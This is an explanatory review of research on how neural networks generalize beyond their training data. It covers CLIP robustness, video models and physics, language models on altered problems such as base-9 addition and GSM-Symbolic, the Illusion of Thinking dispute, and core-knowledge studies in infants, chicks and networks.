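Effective robustness is the difference between a network's accuracy on a new test set and the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the scores of many ImageNet-trained networks. For a network that scores 75% on ImageNet, the curve predicts about 63% on ImageNetV2. If the network scores 69% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is about 6 points.

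CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, did about that well. It learned from 400 million captioned web images. Its "contrastive" training moves the code for each image closer to the code for its own caption and away from the codes for other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a duck" and picks the closest match. No earlier method had made networks much more robust on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

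### Why CLIP is robust

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the phrases used in testing, and the contrastive training. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset of the data lowers a network's accuracy without changing its effective robustness.

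To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on this text and another on the usual labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP. They then used 15 million Flickr images, which are more varied than ImageNet's and on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. They trained a network first on the images alone, then on labels found by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the changed images, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP-style training. Rewording the test phrases didn't improve robustness beyond what lower accuracy explained, and contrastive training on ImageNet alone improved it little or not at all.

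That leaves the distribution of the training images, and Fang and colleagues credit its diversity. This supports the empiricist's strategy but doesn't show why it works. CLIP may have formed a better concept of a duck from varied photographs, or it may have seen many drawn ducks, since images from the web include sketches and paintings.

### Removing the drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these possibilities. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that CLIP still generalized well after they removed near-copies of the test images from its training data. But at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics.

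For the new study they labelled 19,000 web images by hand, mainly according to whether fine texture survived, and trained a classifier on them to sort about 200 million more. This gave them 57 million images that were almost certainly natural and 16 million that were almost certainly renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test collections, then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images.

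| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained only on natural images, with no renditions, were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on the same number of random web images. This ratio changed little between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger datasets, and conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

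"Illusion" is too strong, because 17.8% is far above chance. Some of that may come from stray renditions among the 57 million images, since the classifier's estimated precision of 98% would allow about a million doubtful ones. But models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. They had evidently learned something useful about drawings from the photographs, even if it wasn't enough by itself.

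### Rare concepts

A picture can also be unfamiliar because of its subject. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in large training collections, in both the image and its caption. They compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models on "zero-shot" tests, for which a model gets no task-specific training. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

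accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log(number of training examples of the concept)

If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds a certain number of points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same number. The pattern also held for a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the tests, and for models trained entirely on synthetic images. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's success comes largely from the test concepts appearing in its training data, so "zero-shot" is a misleading name.

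They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of these concepts may be harder to recognize for reasons other than rarity, and rare concepts still appear in the training data. The results are therefore mainly evidence of how slowly these models learn from examples, and weaker evidence of how far a concept extends once they have learned it. The gap narrowed with scale. Among the higher-capacity models, a gain of one point on ImageNet went with a gain of about 1.6 points on the rare concepts.

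### Videos of moving balls

A network that has learned a law of motion could apply it at speeds it never saw in training. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using simulated videos of simple shapes. They trained their models from scratch, so they knew what was in the training data. Each model received the first three frames of a video and generated the rest, and the researchers measured the speeds of the balls in the generated frames.

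The simplest videos showed one ball moving at a constant speed, which was between 1 and 4 in the training videos. With 3 million training videos, a model with 310 million weights had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos within the training ranges, barely above the measurement error of 0.010. On balls with speeds or sizes outside those ranges, its error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the ranges. For a smaller model, that error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

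The only rule here is that the speed stays constant, and a ReLU network given the speed as a number can learn to extrapolate such a rule. The video model receives pixels, so it must also find a representation of speed that works outside its training range.

Within the range of training speeds, success depended on how large the gaps in the data were. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls moving at speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, then showed it balls moving at speeds in between. The generated balls tended to drift towards one of the trained speeds. When the researchers narrowed the gap or moved some of the training videos into it, the model interpolated well. In a similar experiment with two colliding balls, errors were small for untrained pairs of speeds inside the convex hull of the training pairs and large outside it. The hull is a useful guide here because there are only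 two speeds, rather than thousands of pixels. However, the drifting balls show that a point inside the hull can still be too far from the data.

New combinations of objects were easier. Kang and colleagues made videos in which a red ball and four other objects fell and collided. They chose the four from eight types, which allows 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. Ten people judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible.

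| Combinations in training | Training videos | Weights in the model | Judged impossible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 90 million | 24% |

For combinations seen in training, the rate was 2 or 3% throughout. The six combinations in the smallest set already included every pair of object types, so training on all the pairs wasn't enough. The number of videos rose along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

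### How the video model matched new cases to old ones

Kang and colleagues think that the models imitate the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. In one test, the training videos showed fast balls moving in both directions. When a model received the opening frames of a slow ball, it sometimes generated a video in which the ball suddenly reversed direction.

To find out what counts as close, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, the model turned it into a square, and it turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 tests. Similar tests with other pairs of features showed which ones the model tended to preserve, from most to least: color, size, velocity, shape. The preference for size over velocity was only slight when they repeated that test with another system's video encoder.

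The training videos showed only red balls and blue squares, so they fit two rules equally well: objects keep their shape, and red things are balls. Observed emeralds likewise fit both "green" and "grue". The model's inductive bias favoured the rule that red things are balls, which a person would find absurd. More videos of the same kind couldn't correct this, but a few red squares might.

Pretraining on web videos didn't solve the problem either. Kang and colleagues further trained Stable Video Diffusion, a model pretrained on such videos, on the constant-speed task. Its error was 0.051 within the training ranges and 0.908 outside them, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for a model trained from scratch. They attribute this to the large difference between web videos and their simple simulations, but they tested only one pretrained model.

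### Newer video models

Commercial video models produce far more convincing physics. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Google's Veo 3 can generate a basketball bouncing downstairs that obeys gravity, conserves momentum and deforms realistically on impact. But the web has plenty of videos of bouncing balls, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar cases. Another problem, described in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), is that if the written prompt mentions a falling apple, the model may show it falling because of the prompt and not because it represents gravity.

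*WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a generated video one point for each of five physical laws it follows. For example, objects shouldn't pass through one another or float. This test catches visible violations, but it may miss a ball whose speed drops from 5 to 4 without a physical cause, which Kang and colleagues' measurements would detect.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models capture regularities associated with physical behaviour, such as things usually falling, but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. That standard is demanding, since people's everyday expectations about moving objects don't follow exact laws either. Tests modelled on infant experiments, which bear on core knowledge, require less precision.

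### A model of orbits that didn't find gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems it predicted the next positions with an *R*² above 0.9999.

You can't tell from good predictions what the network would do with a new task, so the researchers devised an "inductive bias probe". They trained the network further on a small set of examples of a related task and looked at how it generalized. Under Newton's laws, a planet's motion depends on masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned these laws should give similar answers for orbits that are similar in these quantities. Across 100 small datasets, this network often gave similar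 answers for very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones.

They also asked it for the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance and *G* is a constant. The network received the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. A simple method that knew the true positions, velocities and masses, and averaged the two most similar examples, did well with the same 1%.

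Next they trained the network on forces in thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula to describe its predictions. The search gave a different wrong formula for each of five samples of systems, and most of the formulas didn't include the distance. Their details mean little because the predictions they describe were poor, but it matters that no single law fitted the predictions across the samples.

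The difficulty of inferring a planet's mass from its orbit doesn't explain the network's failure on our solar system. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, but the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that the masses dropped out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion does carry information about both, and it still didn't recover Newton's law.

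Experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in Othello games, and their top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. When they trained such a network further to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept little beyond what it needed to predict moves.

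Predicting orbits doesn't require the concept of force either. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed one of Kepler's ellipses. Newton also had evidence from falling bodies, the Moon and the tides, which a single law of gravity explains. The ten million simulated solar systems all show the same phenomenon, and nothing in them favours a law of force over a good description of ellipses.

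Built-in knowledge can help close the gap. Vafa and colleagues cite a graph neural network by Lemos and colleagues (2023) that did recover the law of gravity from orbits. Its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion, the kind of domain-specific knowledge that nativists think learners need.

### Does scale change the kind of generalization?

If more data changed how a network generalizes, its performance on cases the data don't cover should improve as the data grow. A hundredfold increase in data didn't improve performance on ball speeds outside the training data. Performance on drawings did improve somewhat, since training on photographs made drawings easier to learn. In both experiments, adding examples of the missing cases helped far more than adding more of the same data. Most of the benefit of scale in these studies therefore comes from covering a wider range of cases.

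Recombination is the main exception. Kang and colleagues trained a model on videos in which either a blue square or a red ball moved, but never both. The model correctly generated videos in which both moved at once. If a network can treat the parts of a scene separately, each new part lets it handle many more combinations it has not seen. Varied data seem to encourage this separate treatment, as Uselis and colleagues also found for images.

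The networks in these controlled experiments were much smaller than today's largest models and could not work through a problem in steps, so larger models may generalize differently.

Recombination matters most where the world varies in many ways at once. Kang and colleagues give the example of a robot whose speeds, joint positions, camera angles, backgrounds and goals all vary. Just ten settings for each of these five would give 100,000 combinations, and real speeds and angles vary continuously. No dataset can include every case, so a robot that learns from experience has to recombine what it has seen. Even recombination wouldn't be enough for speeds beyond its training range.

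## Do language models solve problems that differ from their training text?

A large language model trains on so much text that researchers can seldom be sure a test problem is new to it. The training data may contain the problem or a close variant of it, which researchers call contamination. A model can then score well on the test by remembering answers.

Researchers can partly get around this by altering a kind of problem that models solve well. They keep the reasoning it requires but change a familiar detail, such as the numbers or a convention that people take for granted, and then compare scores on the two versions. A model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on familiar examples should do worse on the altered version. The altered version can appear in the training text, as long as it is much rarer there than the original.

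### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on altered versions of eleven tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 36 and 45, first add 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 82, where base 10 gives 81. Someone who understands carrying in base 10 only has to replace ten with nine.

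The table shows how often GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, added correctly in different bases.

| Base | Answering directly | Working step by step | Step by step, with 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

A model could fail this test by ignoring the instruction to use base 9. To check, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so it usually followed the convention in a simple case, even though it could not apply it reliably in a sum.

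The results suggest that familiarity mattered more than any added difficulty in the altered task. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, but sums in base 8 are longer still, and GPT-4 did much better on them. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the web contains more arithmetic in those bases than in 9 or 11.

However, adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4's step-by-step score in base 9 from 38.6% to 48.1%, and adding sixteen raised it to 88.4%. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so GPT-4 probably already had most of the ability it needed.

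Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the researchers told it that the language numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, its score fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. Models still beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite.

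### Accuracy that follows the probability of the answer

A model can also do worse on the same task when the only change is that the right answer is less likely as a piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected this in *Embers of Autoregression* because language models train mainly on predicting the next word of internet text. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

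Bayes' rule, which says how to weigh evidence against prior expectations, helps to explain the result:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If a decoder follows the cipher exactly, P(input | answer) is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, so P(answer), which measures how common the answer is, has no effect. It matters only if the decoder is unsure what the input says. The effect of probability on GPT-4's answers therefore suggests that it was not following the rule exactly and chose likely text where it was unsure. In one example, the coded sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," and GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

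That message used a shift of 12. GPT-4 perfectly decoded the same sentence when it was encoded with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common on the internet. A preference for likely text helps with reading bad handwriting, but it causes errors in a task with one exact answer.

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to struggle, so its scores don't show how often it makes such errors in ordinary use. They also left out the effects of the training that follows next-word prediction.

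### School mathematics with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. In some versions they also added clauses, such as another price change and a discount in a question about the cost of a phone call. In others they added a remark that looks relevant but isn't.

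| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the stronger models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that contamination inflated the original scores, but acknowledge that the drop is not statistically significant under a test other researchers prefer. The smaller models had clearer trouble with extra clauses, though longer questions are also harder for people.

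Problems with irrelevant remarks are the most telling test. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini, a small OpenAI model, subtracted the five and answered 185. School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model trained on them could learn to use every number in the calculation, which gives the wrong answer here.

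Showing a model eight correctly solved versions of the same question that lacked the remark usually left its score about the same, although examples had fixed the problem in base 9. In a separate experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. The model improved slightly on that kind of problem but got worse on problems with two extra clauses.

### How reasoning models are trained

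In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early example, did best in the table above on both extra clauses and irrelevant remarks.

The written working lets the model search while it solves a problem. It can try an approach, check the result, find a contradiction and start again. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which means any search, reasoning or further training that a system does on the problem it is given. Writing down intermediate results also lets the model carry out longer calculations than it could in a single pass.

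Models learn to use this working through reinforcement learning, which means training on rewards. The method needs problems with answers that a program can check, such as a number to compare with a known solution or computer code to run against tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and every attempt gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, the training then adjusts each weight *w* as follows for each attempt:

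new *w* = old *w* + η × (reward − average reward) × (slope of log *P* with respect to *w*)

Here η is the step size and *P* is the probability that the model gives to that attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes have a factor of 0.75, which makes them more probable, and the six failures have a factor of −0.25, which makes them less probable. Habits like checking a result become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often, so nobody has to label the good steps.

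Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues explain in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that people have written little high-quality step-by-step reasoning, and that it is expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for it by letting a model learn from the results of its own attempts as well as from human text, which suits an empiricist account of learning. But rewards directly teach a model to solve only the kinds of problem that a program can check, and researchers disagree about how much new ability this training adds.

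Shojaee and colleagues let ordinary models make several attempts at each problem, using as much computation as a reasoning model, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did clearly better on the harder AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and on puzzles of medium difficulty. So on familiar kinds of problem, reinforcement learning may mostly raise the chance of getting a solution right first time.

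*OMEGA* (2025) gives a more precise way to ask what such training adds. Large collections of training problems mix topics and levels of difficulty, so it is hard to tell which skills a model took from them. *OMEGA* therefore pairs training problems with test problems that differ from them in a controlled way, and distinguishes three kinds of generalization:

- Exploratory generalization means solving harder problems of a familiar kind.
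- Compositional generalization means joining skills that the model learned separately, such as finding a common divisor of polynomials and finding a polynomial's roots.
- Transformative generalization means giving up a familiar method for a different one.

Counting problems illustrate the last kind. A model can count the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts by going through the six possible combinations of letters and adding up the arrangements of each, which gives 130. Other counting problems have too many cases to list, and the solver has to think of working in reverse, for example by counting the arrangements to exclude. Larger versions of a familiar puzzle, like those in the dispute below, mainly test exploratory generalization.

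### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

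The models did well on small puzzles, but on all four their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote out less reasoning as they neared the point of failure, although they were well short of their length limit. Including a solution method in the prompt made no difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, made more than 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower but failed after about four moves in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

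Lawsen (2025) objected to Shojaee and colleagues' conclusions in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. Models also sometimes deliberately cut their answers short, writing that the list of moves would otherwise be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models nearly always succeeded.

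Lawsen admits that this retest had too few trials, and that models failed well before they reached the token limit. A limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows the moves for 12 or 13 disks, while most models failed before nine. The program is also weak evidence about unfamiliar problems, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that probably appeared many times in the models' training text.

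Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They also reported that on eight-disk towers the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of space.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, the model began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This version takes 197 crossings but is easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a puzzle's solution is therefore a poor guide to how much search it requires.

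The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi has a simpler explanation than a failure to reason. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is

*p*^(2^*n* − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if *p* = 99% | If *p* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

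A steady error rate of 1% per move would thus make accuracy collapse at about the size where the models failed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested models on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks labelled in random order, so that they could not recite a memorised list of moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the results fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't remove this problem, because every stage still has to be right.

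Random slips don't explain all the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, although a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both. Slips are also unlikely to explain failures on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This leaves two separate weaknesses, unreliable execution of long procedures and poor search in puzzles with few solutions. The River Crossing failures are better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems.

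### Results from 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain size, which varied between puzzles, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

Utsho and colleagues argue that a system with genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But their paper also gives the formula above, which predicts an abrupt collapse on the Tower of Hanoi for any solver that makes occasional slips. They also found that gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others, which is more direct evidence about whether the models have learned a general skill.

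Some of the earlier failures had shrunk by the end of 2024. Changing the names and numbers in a problem barely affected GPT-4o, and adding two clauses barely affected o1-preview. Irrelevant remarks still lowered o1-preview's accuracy by nearly a fifth, and the models tested in 2026 still had trouble with long exact procedures. Some stronger models released since then have solved problems in research mathematics, but that doesn't show that they can carry out a thousand moves without an error.

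Altered problems also become less useful as tests over time. Wu and colleagues and Mirzadeh and colleagues published their test material, so newer models may have trained on it. A perfect score in base-9 arithmetic today would be weaker evidence of a general method than the same score in 2023. Researchers therefore need to keep altering problems in new ways.

### People and unfamiliar versions

People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a problem. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most fail when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but most succeed when a logically similar rule says that beer drinkers must be over a certain age. Some nativists attribute the difference to an innate module for detecting cheats, while an empiricist can attribute it to people's experience with such rules. People also read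 what they expect to see, which makes proofreading difficult, so GPT-4's errors with ciphers are somewhat like human ones.

Wu and colleagues think people may do worse in base 9 when they have to work quickly, but could adapt given enough time to reason and correct themselves. They didn't test this. Reasoning models also get extra time by writing out more steps, so a fair comparison would have to measure how much people and models each improve with more time.

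The AIME, a mathematics competition, is a rare benchmark with human scores for comparison. Shojaee and colleagues note that people scored higher on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower. The 2025 questions were apparently not harder for people, so the models may have scored lower because their training data had included the 2024 questions.

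## Must basic knowledge of objects, number and agents be built in?

Core knowledge theory holds that people, like the graph network that recovered the law of gravity, start with domain-specific knowledge, though people's knowledge is much cruder. If the theory is right, a network without such knowledge may need enormous amounts of data to make sense of ordinary scenes, or may never manage it. Psychologists have tested infants and newborn animals for this knowledge, and computer scientists have since given networks versions of the same tests.

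### The core systems

Spelke and Katherine Kinzler set out the theory in a 2007 article, *Core Knowledge*. Spelke's later book, *What Babies Know* (2022), describes six systems. The article did not list the system for forms separately, and it only suggested the one for social partners. Each system deals with one kind of thing and has its own principles and limits, which help researchers recognise it in infants, adults and other animals.

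The three principles for objects are that they hold together as bounded wholes (cohesion), travel along connected, unobstructed paths (continuity), and affect one another only by touching (contact). The contact principle doesn't apply to agents, which can start moving by themselves and whose actions infants interpret as aimed at goals.

The number system is approximate. In experiments by Fei Xu and Spelke, six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. The system for places relies on the shape of the surroundings. Linda Hermer and Spelke found that disoriented toddlers used the shape of a room to search for a hidden toy and ignored the colour of its walls.

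### The drawbridge experiment

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers often measure how long they look at things. In the violation-of-expectation method, an infant sees two similar events, one of which is physically impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible event, researchers take this as a sign that it surprised them.

Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used the method with five-month-olds in 1985. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. An experimenter then put a box behind the screen, so that the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen stopped where it would have touched the box and swung back. In the impossible event, it completed the half-circle as though the box had gone, and the box was there again when the screen returned.

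The infants had already seen the full swing many times. If they had only wanted something new, they would have looked longer at the shorter swing, but they looked longer at the full swing, which was impossible with the box in the way. When the box stood beside the screen, out of its path, they no longer preferred the full swing. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that the infants knew the hidden box was still there and expected it to stop the screen. Because infants of this age don't search for hidden objects, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had thought they don't understand that the objects still exist.

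### Disputes over looking time and early learning

Susan Rivera and colleagues challenged this reading in 1999. In their version, infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way, which suggests that they simply prefer more movement. Other critics pointed out that the impossible event was also the familiar one, which infants may prefer until they are bored with it. The controls in the original experiment address both objections, but because researchers disagree over the results, a single looking-time study is weak evidence.

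Total looking time can also miss an infant's reaction. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites a study in which infants' looking at particular regions of a scene revealed a sensitivity that their total looking time did not, and another in which changes in pupil size over time were more informative than an average.

In a well-known experiment on early knowledge of agents, infants who had watched a puppet show preferred a character that helped another to one that hindered it. When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment together, the infants chose the helper no more often than chance.

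Another objection is that infants have the knowledge but learned it rather than being born with it. An infant awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours of experience by the age of five months. Some physical knowledge clearly grows with experience. Baillargeon herself found that young infants expect an object to stay up if it touches a support at all, and only later take into account how much of it rests there. Nativists can reply that later learning refines an innate starting point, but studies of five-month-olds can't show what that starting point was.

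### Chicks raised in controlled worlds

Researchers can control everything a chick sees from hatching, which would be unethical with a human infant. Chicks can see and walk soon after they hatch, and they imprint, treating the first conspicuous moving thing they see as a parent and staying close to it. A researcher can therefore find out what a chick recognises by watching which of two screens it approaches.

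Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. For their first week they saw it from a limited range of angles. They then preferred it to an unfamiliar object even when both screens showed views they had never seen. The chicks generalized from very narrow experience, but that experience had to be of the right kind. In later work from Wood's laboratory, chicks that had seen only objects changing abruptly from view to view did not develop the ability.

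Object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, seems to depend much less on experience. Wood, Spelke and colleagues reported in 2024 that chicks raised in a virtual world where objects never hid one another still passed tests of object permanence. Other chicks saw thousands of events in which an object went out of sight in one place and reappeared in another, and never saw an object behave normally. They still searched as though hidden objects stay where they are.

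If the chicks had learned object permanence from what they saw, the second group should have learned the opposite. This is the best evidence for innate knowledge of objects, because it rules out the usual empiricist explanation that these animals learn permanence by watching objects. Chicks also seem to have some grasp of number. Rosa Rugani, Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara showed chicks a few days old balls disappearing behind two screens, and the chicks went to the screen that hid more of them.

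But human infants may differ from chicks. A chick has to follow its mother soon after hatching, while a human infant cannot move far for months, so the infant has more time to learn and less need for knowledge at birth.

### A network that receives objects ready-made

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind tested a network called PLATO on problems like those used to test infants. PLATO learned from computer-generated videos of simple moving shapes, along with masks marking which pixels in each frame belonged to each object. It encoded each object separately as a short list of numbers and learned to predict the next lists from the earlier ones.

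The researchers then showed PLATO pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, covering five concepts such as continuity and solidity (solid objects can't pass through one another). They measured how far each video departed from PLATO's predictions and counted a larger error on the impossible video as success. PLATO succeeded on all five concepts. Comparison networks that used one code for the whole scene did much worse.

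PLATO's masks had already divided the scene into objects, so the network had to learn only how objects behave. In Spelke's terms, the designers supplied something close to cohesion and the network learned something like continuity. The result supports the idea that some knowledge of objects makes other knowledge easier to learn.

### Learning from natural video without masks

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that receives no object masks. It learns from ordinary videos with parts hidden. An encoder turns the visible parts into codes, and a predictor estimates the codes of the hidden parts. A second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, supplies the target codes. Because the network predicts codes instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable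 detail.

To test the network, the researchers gave it the opening frames of a video and let it predict the codes of the rest. Its "surprise" is the prediction error:

surprise = average distance between predicted and actual codes

V-JEPA had a larger error on the impossible video than on the possible one in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a test with simple animated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two similar tests. Untrained copies of V-JEPA, a network that predicts pixels, and two large models that answer questions about videos in words all scored near 50%, the chance level.

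Garrido and colleagues concluded that understanding intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired core knowledge. The way their network, V-JEPA, learns isn't specific to physics, and when they hid random spots in the training videos instead of large blocks, its score on the IntPhys test fell by only about 5 points. The choice of videos mattered more, since training only on short clips of hand movements left the network near chance, while tutorial videos worked best.

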